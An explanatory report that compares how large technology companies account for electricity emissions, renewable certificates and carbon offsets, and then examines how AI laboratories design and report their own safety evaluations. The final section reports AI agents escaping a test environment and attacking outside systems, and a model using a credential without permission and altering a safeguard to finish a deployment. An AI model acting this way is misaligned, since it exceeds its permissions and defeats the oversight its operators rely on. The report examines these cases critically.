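The gap between the two methods is large at all four companies. Google's figures in the table come from the Alphabet report, and Microsoft's from its fact sheet. Amazon's come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company, and Meta's from Ernst & Young's report of the same title (2025). All the figures cover the whole company, so Amazon's include its warehouses and electric vans.

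| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Market-based as a share of location-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 19% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 23% |
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 17% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 0.02% |

Meta's market-based Scope 2 figure for 2024 is 1,358 tonnes, about 1/4,400 of its location-based figure. Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) reports a total of 48,826 tonnes for Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2. About 97 percent of that was Scope 1, which covers direct emissions such as those from burning fuel on site. A reader who saw only that total would conclude that electricity contributes little to the climate impact of one of the world's largest data center operators. These figures are a year older than Google's and Amazon's, and *Meta rethinks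 climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that Meta's total emissions rose by 45 percent in 2025.

Amazon uses the market-based method for its overall carbon footprint and reports 80.85 million tonnes for 2025, of which purchased electricity is about 5 percent. If Amazon used its location-based figure for electricity, the footprint would be about 99 million tonnes and electricity would make up 22 percent. The location-based figure appears only in a footnote in the Ernst & Young report.

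Google, Microsoft and Amazon all report that they matched 100 percent of their electricity with renewable energy, yet each also reports more than two million tonnes of market-based emissions. This is possible because the two figures follow different rules. Alphabet calculates its percentage by dividing its worldwide total of renewable electricity by its worldwide electricity use, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortage in another. For market-based emissions, companies have to match their electricity with purchases in the same market.

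Alphabet's regional figures suggest that the shortage is mainly in Asia-Pacific. In North America its market-based emissions are 7 percent of its location-based emissions, while in Asia-Pacific they are 84 percent. Asia-Pacific accounts for two-thirds of the company's market-based total. Google also publishes an hourly score for carbon-free energy, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the Asia-Pacific score was only 13 percent in 2025. S&P Global attributes this partly to a lack of land for solar and wind farms in places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

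The percentage also includes renewable power that Alphabet never contracted for. If a fifth of a local grid's electricity comes from dams and wind farms, Alphabet can count that fifth toward its total. Microsoft does the same. In the year to June 2025, on-site generation and long-term contracts covered 93 percent of its electricity, and the renewable part of its grid supply brought the total to 100 percent.

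Companies have some choice over which emissions they count in Scope 2. In 2025, Alphabet counted emissions from cooling and other overhead in the data centers it rents under Scope 3, the category for a company's suppliers and customers. It reported 555,000 tonnes for leased facilities in that category. Adding them to Scope 2 would raise the company's market-based figure by up to a fifth, though its location-based figure would barely change.

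ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) reports that Google's Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 2 percent in 2025 while its electricity use rose by 37 percent. Google credits its clean energy purchases for the drop in emissions. A year earlier, Computer Weekly quoted a critic named Ressel, who accused the company of reporting only market-based emissions to obscure its real ones. That accusation is overstated, since Alphabet publishes both market-based and location-based figures, but the 2015 rule doesn't stop companies from choosing which one to put in the headline.

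### Microsoft stops buying spot certificates

Microsoft is an unusually clear example of how certificates affect a company's reported emissions. In February 2025 it stopped buying spot certificates, and it left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. Its electricity use rose by 24 percent that year and its location-based emissions by 21 percent, but its market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, from 259,090 to 2,707,428 tonnes.

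If market-based emissions had stayed at the same share of location-based emissions as the year before, they would have been about 313,000 tonnes. The missing certificates account for most of the other 2.4 million tonnes or so. Nearly all of the increase was in Asia and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In North America, the market-based figure stayed at about a thousand tonnes, presumably because Microsoft's long-term contracts there already covered its electricity use.

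According to the fact sheet, Microsoft matched 100 percent of its electricity in the year to June 2023, but its "direct" renewable share was 59 percent. The direct share includes the grid's own renewable power and leaves out spot certificates, so spot certificates must have covered at least 41 percent of Microsoft's electricity.

Microsoft, one of the largest corporate buyers, describes the certificates it gave up as "non-additional" in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). This means that buying them did not cause any clean generation or emissions cuts beyond what would have happened anyway. The same report states that Microsoft matched 100 percent of its electricity with renewable energy that year. Both statements are consistent with its accounts because the company had replaced most of the spot certificates with long-term contracts, and the percentage is a global total.

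### Owning clean power and causing it

A company that says it is "powered by 100 percent renewable energy" could mean that it bought and retired one certificate for every megawatt-hour it used, or that its purchases put as much clean power on the grid as it took from it. An auditor can check the first claim against the tracking system's records, but checking the second requires working out what would have happened without the purchases. A company can usually prove only that it owns the certificates, while many readers will assume that its purchases reduced emissions.

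The solar example shows how much the two can differ. If the farm was already running and would have sold its certificates to someone else, the purchase changes nothing on the grid. If the farm exists only because of the company's contract and displaces power that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, it cuts emissions by 960 tonnes a day. If the company pays for the same farm on a distant grid, where it displaces coal power that emits 0.8 tonnes per MWh, the cut is 1,920 tonnes a day.

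| The solar farm | Annual market-based emissions | Hourly market-based emissions | Change in real emissions from the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running, same grid | 0 tonnes | 640 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| New, same grid | 0 tonnes | 640 tonnes | −960 tonnes |
| New, distant coal-heavy grid | 0 tonnes | 960 tonnes | −1,920 tonnes |

Annual accounting counts all three farms equally, assuming the rules treat both grids as one market. Hourly accounting is stricter about when and where the power is available, but it also fails to distinguish the new local farm from the old one, and it gives no credit for the purchase that does the most good. It better measures how closely a company's clean power matches its use, but it doesn't directly measure what the purchase caused.

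Many respondents to the GHG Protocol's consultation defended the ownership reading. They argued that the market-based method correctly describes what a company has bought and therefore needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses. This position is coherent, but it becomes a problem when a company subtracts the certificates from its emissions and presents the result as progress on climate change, because the subtraction implies that buying the certificates reduced emissions.

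### Do certificates lead to new wind and solar farms?

The case against unbundled certificates is that very few projects depend on them to go ahead. Suppose a planned wind farm expects to earn $30 per MWh from electricity and $1 per MWh from certificates. The certificates add about 3 percent to its income. Nobody has promised to buy them beyond the next year or two, so a bank will give them little weight when it decides whether to lend.

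*Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market* (Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein, 2014) analyzed the economics of American wind projects and concluded that the voluntary certificate market was unlikely to have changed developers' decisions to invest. The finding concerns a period of low prices and short contracts, and doesn't prove that certificates could never matter. If companies wanted more certificates than existing plants could supply, the price would rise, and at $10 or $15 per MWh it might well decide whether a developer builds. But demand can't easily exceed supply, because the many plants that would run anyway can also sell certificates.

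*Creative accounting* (Brander, Gillenwater and Ascui, 2018) argued that companies should not use contracts and certificates to calculate Scope 2 emissions, because the result neither describes the emissions from a company's electricity use nor reflects a real reduction. This market-based method can also reward the wrong decision. A company that cuts its electricity use by 10 percent reduces its location-based emissions, but if it already reports zero by the market-based method, its market-based figure can't improve. Buying cheap certificates may also improve the reported figure by more than an expensive efficiency project would.

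*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) covers 115 companies that had set emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement. Between 2015 and 2019, the companies' reported combined Scope 2 emissions fell by about 31 percent, but without the reductions claimed through certificates, they fell by about 10 percent. The reported decline was fast enough for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, while the adjusted decline was barely fast enough for the weaker goal of staying well below 2°C. The researchers calculated that if companies kept using certificates in the same way, 42 percent of their promised Scope 2 cuts would not reduce real emissions.

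That study relies on the earlier finding that certificates rarely cause new generation and works out what this implies for company targets. It does not independently test the finding. If certificates had some effect, the true reduction would be between 10 and 31 percent.

### What models of the grid add

A long-term contract for a new wind farm looks much better on this evidence because it provides the guaranteed income that spot certificates don't. But it can still fail to add any renewable generation. If the site is good enough, another buyer might have signed a contract for it anyway. If only a few projects can connect to the grid each year, a farm backed by a technology company may displace one that someone else would have built. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the contract, so researchers use computer models that find the cheapest set of power plants for a grid with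 and without the company's purchases.

*System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (Xu, Ricks and colleagues, 2024) compared annual and hourly matching using a model of US electricity. In the model, annual matching had little long-run effect on emissions because companies bought the cheapest wind and solar power available, and much of that capacity would have been profitable to build without them. Hourly matching cost considerably more, but it reduced emissions because it forced buyers to pay for batteries and for plants that can run at night, which the market would not have built on its own.

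Riepin and Brown (2022), in *System-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free electricity procurement in Europe*, found that buyers could cover 90 to 95 percent of their hourly use for only a small premium over annual matching, mainly by adding batteries to wind and solar. Costs rose steeply above that level because the last few percent of use falls on windless winter evenings.

These results depend on the models' assumptions. A model that assumes developers build every profitable project will almost inevitably find that contracts add little. In practice, developers sometimes can't borrow without a guaranteed buyer, even for a profitable project, so a long contract may do more than the model shows. Google, which has aimed since 2020 to run on carbon-free energy around the clock, gave grants to both research programs. The grants are no reason to dismiss the findings, but hourly matching suits Google's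 purchasing strategy better than it suits some of its competitors'.

*A proposed clean-energy rule could shake up corporate America—and your portfolio* (Feibus, 2026) describes a study, commissioned by Meta, that supports the opposite view. The study found that mandatory hourly matching would push Meta to invest in California, where the grid already has more solar power than it can use on some spring days. Meta would have less reason to invest in the Midwest, where coal still generates 30 percent of the electricity. The Midwest is a real example of the distant coal-heavy grid in the table above. A rule that requires clean power to be on the same grid can discourage a company from building where it would cut emissions most. However, annual matching doesn't require companies to build in the most polluting places either, so Meta might not build there even if the rules left it free to choose.

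### The companies' case for their contracts

The companies reply that their purchases have paid for a great deal of new clean power. Amazon reports that its investments have enabled 712 projects in 30 countries, with a combined capacity of 42 gigawatts (GW) once all are running. Its large wind and solar portfolio more than doubled in three years, according to S&P Global (2026). Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) reports over 12 GW of new clean energy agreements in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Feibus credits the certificate market as a whole with helping to add more than 100 GW of renewable capacity in the United States.

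The best argument for the current rules is that the market-based method gave companies a reason to sign clean power contracts, which they could report as progress. The location-based method would have given them almost no credit. Under the current rules, technology companies became some of the world's largest buyers of clean power. Even if other buyers would have taken half of the projects they contracted for, the remaining half would be a substantial addition to the grid.

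The argument applies to long-term contracts that developers needed to build. It doesn't cover spot certificates from existing plants, which until recently made up a large part of Microsoft's claim, or the renewable share of ordinary grid supply. It covers future projects only once they are running. S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of Microsoft's contracted carbon-free capacity is still in planning, and Google notes that its total includes energy storage and that actual generation may differ from what it contracted for. The phrases "helping to spark" and "enabled" also don't specify how many of the projects would have gone ahead anyway.

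The length of a contract with an existing plant does not determine whether the deal adds to the electricity supply. Amazon has agreed to buy 1,900 MW of nuclear power from Talen Energy through 2042. It argues that such contracts provide stable prices and help keep nuclear plants open, so the deal's effect on supply depends on whether the plant was at risk of closing. Microsoft's agreement with Constellation is for a reactor at Three Mile Island that shut down in 2019, and restarting it would add to today's supply.

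A company that moves its money from spot certificates to new projects also has to report higher emissions at first, because a certificate from an old dam counts immediately, while an unfinished wind farm produces none. Microsoft reported that its total emissions rose by 25 percent in the year it made the switch, and the increase in market-based Scope 2 emissions accounts for about 60 percent of that rise. Its reported emissions would have risen much less if it had kept buying the certificates it considered ineffective.

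## Carbon-neutral claims and the offsets behind them

A company usually calls itself carbon neutral when it has bought enough carbon offsets to equal the emissions it counts. Each offset, or carbon credit, stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, avoided or removed elsewhere. The company retires the credit, as it would a renewable energy certificate, and subtracts the tonne from its own total. Unlike certificates, which apply only to electricity, offsets can cancel emissions of any kind, including those from diesel generators and flights.

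Companies use several similar phrases, which commit them to different things:

| Claim | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Carbon neutral | Credits of any kind equal the emissions it has chosen to count |
| Net zero | It has cut emissions deeply, and removals from the air balance the rest |
| Carbon negative | It removes more than it emits |
| 100 percent renewable | Its renewable purchases over a year equal its electricity use |
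| 24/7 carbon-free | Clean power, which may be nuclear, covers its use in every hour on the same grid |

Usage varies, but the difference between "carbon neutral" and "net zero" is important. Google's *2024 Environmental Report* uses the UN climate science panel's definition of net zero, which requires removals to balance emissions. Credits for preventing deforestation can therefore count toward carbon neutrality but not net zero.

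### How emissions can double under a neutral claim

Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes in its first year and buys 100,000 credits at $5 each. Five years later it has built more data centers, emits 200,000 tonnes and buys 200,000 credits.

| | First year | Sixth year |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted | 100,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |
| Credits retired | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Net emissions reported | 0 | 0 |
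| Cost of credits | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The company is carbon neutral in both years, and an auditor would have to agree. If every credit represents a real one-tonne cut in emissions, the claim is also fair, because someone else's emissions fell by as much as the company's rose. So its fairness depends on the quality of the credits and on which emissions the company counts.

The rules leave companies a lot of freedom on both points, and some of the people who wrote them sell offsets. The British specification of 2010 was a public document, and ISO replaced it with an international standard in 2023. But a competing set of rules, the CarbonNeutral Protocol, comes from a London firm now called Climate Impact Partners, which owns the "CarbonNeutral" trademark, certifies companies that want to use it and sells them credits. Such a firm earns more when a client offsets a tonne than when the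 client cuts one. The Environmental Resources Trust, a nonprofit that also ran a registry of offset projects, checked Google's first carbon footprint. This shows how closely certification and the offset trade overlapped, though it isn't evidence that the check was lax.

### Why sellers gain from a high baseline

An offset project earns credits for the difference between what it emits and its baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without it:

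Credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − emissions the project pushes elsewhere

Suppose a developer protects a forest and predicts that farmers and loggers would otherwise clear 2,000 hectares a year. With the project in place, they clear 500. If each cleared hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and no clearing moves elsewhere, the project earns 1,500 × 400, or 600,000 credits, one for each tonne avoided. But if only 700 hectares would have been cleared without the project, it saved just 200 hectares, or 80,000 tonnes. The other 520,000 credits represent no avoided emissions, and at $5 each they would sell for $2.6 million a year.

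Satellite images can confirm the 500 hectares, but nobody can observe the 2,000. The people involved have little reason to question the second figure. The developer gets more credits to sell, the buyer gets cheaper ones, the auditor works for the developer, and the registry charges a fee for each credit it issues. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standards often let developers choose the data and methods that produce the most credits.

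Some offset developers have also changed their operations to earn more credits. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined chemical plants that earned credits for destroying potent greenhouse gases in their waste. Once the plants could earn credits for larger volumes of these gases, they produced more of them than ever before.

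### What studies of offset quality found

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared each of 26 forest projects in six countries with a weighted mix of unprotected areas where deforestation had previously followed a similar path. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eighteen of the 26 had enough data to compare credits with results. Those 18 were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.4 million, or 6 percent, matched real reductions.

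Verra, the registry that had certified the projects, disputed the findings, and a group of forest scientists published a rebuttal arguing that the comparison areas were poorly matched and the deforestation data unreliable. The objection has some force because the researchers' baseline is also an estimate of what would have happened without the projects, which nobody could observe, though the researchers were not selling credits based on it. In late 2023, Verra adopted a new method that no longer lets forest project developers draw up their own baselines.

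Probst and colleagues looked at many more kinds of project. They searched almost 65,000 papers for experiments and careful observational studies, and found 14 that covered 2,346 projects. These projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued. The researchers estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions, with large differences between types:

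| Project type | Credits that represent real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reductions |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reductions |

At 16 percent, the growing company in the example would have actual net emissions of 84,000 tonnes in its first year and 168,000 in its sixth.

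The 25 percent for avoided deforestation is about four times the 2023 estimate, even though West is an author of both papers, so the exact numbers depend heavily on which projects and methods are included. The review found no suitable studies of landfill methane, and the average for the four-fifths of credits that nobody has studied well could be better or worse. Still, the estimates for most project types in the table would have to be very wrong for those credits to deliver the reductions they claim.

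Most of this criticism concerns credits for avoided emissions. A 2025 synthesis, 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that credits for removing carbon through tree planting and soil management are also often exaggerated. That is a problem for net-zero and carbon-negative pledges, which depend on removals.

### Google drops its neutral claim

Google announced in June 2007 that it would be carbon neutral by the end of that year. *Carbon neutrality by end of 2007* (Hoelzle, 2007) listed the emissions Google counted, which came from purchased electricity, commuting, business travel, construction and the manufacture of its servers. Hoelzle, then a senior vice president, called offsets a temporary tool. Buying them took longer than the announcement suggests. As of May 2009, Google had offset all of its 2007 emissions and part of those from 2008 (Google, *Reducing our carbon footprint*, 2009).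 In 2020 it also bought credits for its operational emissions from before 2007 (Smart Energy Decisions, *Google retroactively offsets all carbon since founding*, 2020).

Google also narrowed what the claim covered. Google's *10 Years of Carbon Neutrality* (2017) explains that the company had been offsetting some emissions from server manufacturing and construction, using its own rough estimates because there was almost no guidance. It would now spend that money on helping suppliers cut their emissions. This was a reasonable decision, and Google published it, but the company still called its operations carbon neutral after the change. The emissions it stopped offsetting have since become its largest category. The Ernst & Young report for 2025 puts emissions from Alphabet's capital goods, mainly servers and buildings, at almost 9 million tonnes, nearly half of the company's total. That figure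 includes a small amount from the use of products it sold.

The figures in Google's 2024 report show what happened under the neutral claim in its last years:

| Year | Scope 2, location-based (million tonnes) | Scope 2, market-based (million tonnes) | Total emissions, using market-based (million tonnes) | Operations called carbon neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 9.7 | Yes |
| 2020 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 | Yes |
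| 2021 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 | Yes |
| 2023 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 14.3 | No |

Google's operations were carbon neutral every year from 2019 to 2022, even though its market-based emissions from electricity tripled over that period, a larger increase than the invented company's doubling above.

Google announced in July 2024 that it had stopped maintaining carbon neutrality as of 2023. Fortune (2024) attributed this to rising emissions from AI. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is No Longer Claiming to Be Carbon Neutral* (2024) gave a simpler reason: Google had stopped buying cheap offsets in bulk. The second explanation fits the numbers better. Google's emissions from direct sources, electricity, business travel and commuting came to about 3.9 million tonnes in 2023, so even at $10 a credit, it could have kept its claim for about $39 million. Google didn't need anyone's permission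 to drop the claim, and an AI laboratory doesn't need permission to weaken its own safety commitments either.

Google now aims for net zero by 2030 rather than neutrality. It plans to halve its emissions from their 2019 level and balance the rest with removals. ESG Dive reports that the emissions counted toward this goal rose by 18 percent in 2025 and were 81 percent above 2019. To reach half the 2019 level on schedule, Google would have to cut them by 72 percent in five years. Brandt (2026) writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that reaching the company's climate goals "is getting harder" because it is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are getting cleaner.

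Google measures progress toward the goal with an "ambition-based" footprint, which leaves out some purchases and counts some certificates that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol does not recognize. Brandt's figures imply that this footprint was about 14.5 million tonnes in 2025, while the total in the Ernst & Young report is 18.8 million. Google does not currently subtract carbon credits from its footprint. According to ESG Dive, it plans to start counting credits in 2030, both for removals and for destroying "superpollutants", potent gases such as methane. The superpollutant credits may be among the better ones, but they represent avoided emissions, which Google's own 2024 report does not include in its definition of net zero.

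### Microsoft's carbon-negative pledge

In January 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030 and to remove by 2050 as much carbon as it had emitted, directly or through its electricity use, since its founding in 1975. It already called itself carbon neutral, but that claim covered only direct emissions, market-based electricity emissions and business flights. By Microsoft's figures, these came to at most about 660,000 tonnes in the year to June 2024, the last full year before it gave up the claim, or about 4 percent of its total emissions. The 2030 pledge is far more demanding because it covers nearly all of Microsoft's emissions, including those from its suppliers.

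In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying both spot certificates and the removal credits from existing projects that it had used for its annual carbon-neutral claim. It no longer tracks carbon neutrality as a separate measure. The company acknowledged that the change might "temporarily move us out of a carbon-neutral position", but argued that long-term contracts would do more good.

Microsoft's emissions have moved away from its 2030 goal. By the method it uses for the pledge, they rose 58 percent, from 12.9 million tonnes in the year to June 2020 to 20.3 million in the year to June 2025. The end of spot certificates explains part of the latest rise, but most of the five-year increase comes from construction and equipment. Emissions from these capital goods grew from 3.4 to 9.0 million tonnes, about three-quarters of the total increase.

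A year earlier, Microsoft's *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) defended the trend, calling a 23.4 percent rise in emissions since 2020 modest beside a 168 percent increase in energy use. The comparison shows real progress in emissions per unit of energy, but the pledge concerns total emissions.

Microsoft has kept the 2030 goal. It plans to cut its direct and electricity emissions to near zero and its other emissions by more than half, which would leave about 6 million tonnes a year to remove. In 2025 it added 29 removal projects to its earlier contracts. It expects the new projects to remove more than 45 million tonnes over three decades, an average of about 1.5 million a year. Much of the portfolio consists of tree planting and of burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The second method is easier to measure, but the 2025 synthesis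 found that credits from tree planting, among other methods, were exaggerated.

Amazon's emissions have risen, as have Google's and Microsoft's. *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) reports a strong increase at Amazon in 2025.

### Legal limits on neutral claims

Since 27 September 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 has banned companies from telling consumers, on the basis of offsets, that a product has a "neutral, reduced or positive impact" on the environment in terms of greenhouse gas emissions. The ban applies however good the offsets are. Companies may still advertise that they pay for climate projects, as long as they don't mislead anyone.

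The ban applies to claims about products, including services, but not to a general claim that a company is carbon neutral, which courts would have to judge under the broader rules on misleading advertising. It also protects only consumers, and data center operators sell much of their computing to other businesses.

German courts had already restricted such claims. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised "climate-neutral" production in a trade newspaper. The court held that the term could mean either reducing emissions or offsetting them, so the advertisement itself had to explain which. In August 2025 a regional court in Frankfurt barred Apple from advertising a watch in Germany as carbon neutral. Apple's offsets came partly from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, and the leases on three-quarters of the land were due to expire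 in 2029. The court ruled against Apple because it found that consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored for much longer. It did not declare all carbon-neutral claims unlawful.

In 2025, Republican state attorneys general led by Montana's wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, questioning whether the companies had misled the public by claiming to use renewable energy based on certificates. The letter was an inquiry, not a lawsuit, and mainly concerned certificates rather than offsets.

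### What neutral claims paid for

The best defense of carbon-neutral claims is that they gave companies a reason to pay for climate projects that no law required. Google says it funded more than 40 projects in ten years that delivered over 16 million tonnes of offsets. It says its staff interviewed people on site and rejected projects that would have gone ahead without the money, and that its long contracts helped some projects survive a fall in credit prices. This is the company's own account, but some of its credits came from capturing and destroying methane, and a landfill owner who can't sell the gas and faces no rule against releasing it has little reason to pay for the equipment without income from credits.

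When Google dropped its carbon-neutral claim, it at first paid to offset or remove far less carbon. By the end of 2023 it had contracted for about 62,500 tonnes of removals, for delivery by 2030. Even if only a tenth of its earlier offsets were real, they amounted to 1.6 million tonnes, about 25 times as much. The removals should last longer and are easier to verify, and Google had also pledged $200 million to help develop removal technology. Its contracts have since grown to 1.38 million tonnes of removals and over a million tonnes of superpollutant credits, according to ESG Dive.

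Other companies may keep the money, because saying that they paid for a methane project has less advertising value than putting "carbon neutral" on a product. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the 2024 review, suggested in TUM (2024) that regulators should allow credits only for projects that are hard to finance in any other way. Credits would then cost more, and companies would have a stronger reason to cut their own emissions first.

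## Safety evaluations that laboratories run and report themselves

A PUE figure depends on where the operator puts the meter, but a safety evaluation involves more choices, most of which the laboratory makes itself. The laboratory describes how a harm could come about (the threat model), designs a task, picks a version of the model, gives it tools and instructions, scores the answers, compares the score with a threshold, and reports the result in the system card. A different choice at any of these steps can change the reported result.

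### One biology test, step by step

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the model's release, gives enough detail to follow one test from the danger to the conclusion. The danger is that a novice could use the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing lab work and rarely write down. A model that lacks this knowledge would not remove that obstacle.

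The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment and describes two alternatives. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a large part of the scenario with and without the model. This takes more time and people but doesn't depend on picking the right bottleneck. In a relative assessment, the laboratory compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. This is quick, but any mistake about the older model carries over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. In August, after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reassessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

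OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions for the task, so each is worth 1.7 percentage points. A single task can affect the result far more when tasks differ widely in difficulty. The nonprofit METR estimates how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its published range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker, who put the estimate at about 14.5 hours and said that one task more or less could have made it 8 or 20.

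OpenAI then had to choose which version of Astra to test and how much elicitation to use, meaning the prompts, tools, thinking time and number of attempts it gave the model. It tested the ordinary version, which it had trained to refuse some dangerous questions. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83 percent of the time. In tests of safeguards, more attempts make a failure more likely. A model that resists 99 percent of attacks has only a 37 percent chance of resisting 100 independent attacks. OpenAI tried various prompts and tools in its capability tests and describes the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

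Scoring made the biggest difference. Astra got 63.33 percent, below OpenAI's threshold of 80 percent, but its score rose to 90.00 percent when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers as successes. If both scores come from a single run, Astra answered 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused or only partly answered 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra's knowledge of biology, leaves refused questions out of its scores, so its method would give 86.4 percent here.

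| How the 16 refusals count | Calculation | Score | Against the 80 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Left out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| As successes | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% | Above |

OpenAI also chose how to set the threshold. It took the answer that experts most often gave to each question and used the score of those pooled answers, which is usually higher than a typical expert's score. Its other three tests at this level use roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts. On a virology test, that gave a threshold of 31 percent, while the average expert scored 22.1 percent. Astra scored 55.78 percent and would have passed with either figure as the threshold.

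Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as "High" capability in biology, which requires stronger safeguards. The detailed section presents this classification as a precaution that later laboratory studies might overturn. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of those three tests because they may have become too easy to be informative. The summary states only that Astra reaches the High level.

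OpenAI published both scores and relied on the one that made its model look more dangerous, so none of this is gaming. But the questions are secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test, see which questions Astra refused or check that OpenAI's software identified the refusals correctly. The entry also doesn't give the number of experts behind the baseline, the number of attempts per question or a score for a "helpful-only" version, one trained not to refuse, which would have measured Astra's knowledge directly.

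### The tested model and the model in use

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. A capability result for Mythos therefore shows what Fable might do if its safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, using tools on its own, without the additional safeguards that customers encounter. For a test of planning a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant. These choices make the results look worse than ordinary use would, which is sensible when the question is how much depends on the safeguards.

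Other differences can hide a danger. Outside testers often get a short time with an unfinished version of a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with what OpenAI calls a near-final version of Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. A laboratory may also leave a product out of its card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

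The largest gap concerns models that a company is using but has not released. An unreleased model can do damage, whereas a data center that hasn't opened can't waste much electricity. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked outside systems. When it later realized that Astra might reach the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability, it strengthened the controls further and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet them. The public learned about these precautions from a card published when the model was released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine internal use for this reason.

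OpenAI has tried to make at least one test resemble real use. It replayed conversations from 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 cases, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Examples included using a credential without permission and changing a safeguard to complete a deployment. OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging risk inside the company than outside it, because customers use the model differently.

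### When a safety score measures capability

A safety score can rise because a laboratory made its model safer or because it made the model more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Safetywashing*. They collected scores on twelve tests of capabilities such as mathematics, logic and common sense for 27 base models, which had been through only the first stage of training, and 26 chat models. For each group, they used the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models as a general capability score. Among the chat models, it captured about 71 percent of the variation in test scores.

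They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are identical, zero means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The researchers also calculated correlations with the amount of computing used in training. The results for chat models on two benchmarks that laboratories used as measures of alignment were:

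| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge's rating of answers to 80 multi-turn questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By this standard, the two alignment benchmarks largely measured capability. Ren and colleagues reported that many other safety benchmarks also correlated highly with capability, and warned of "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

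With 26 models, a measured correlation of 62 percent is compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent. The estimate is even less certain because models from the same family aren't fully independent. An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since a model that misunderstands fewer instructions will probably cause fewer accidents. But the laboratory can't take credit for it as safety work, just as a company that buys a certificate from an old dam can't take credit for new clean power.

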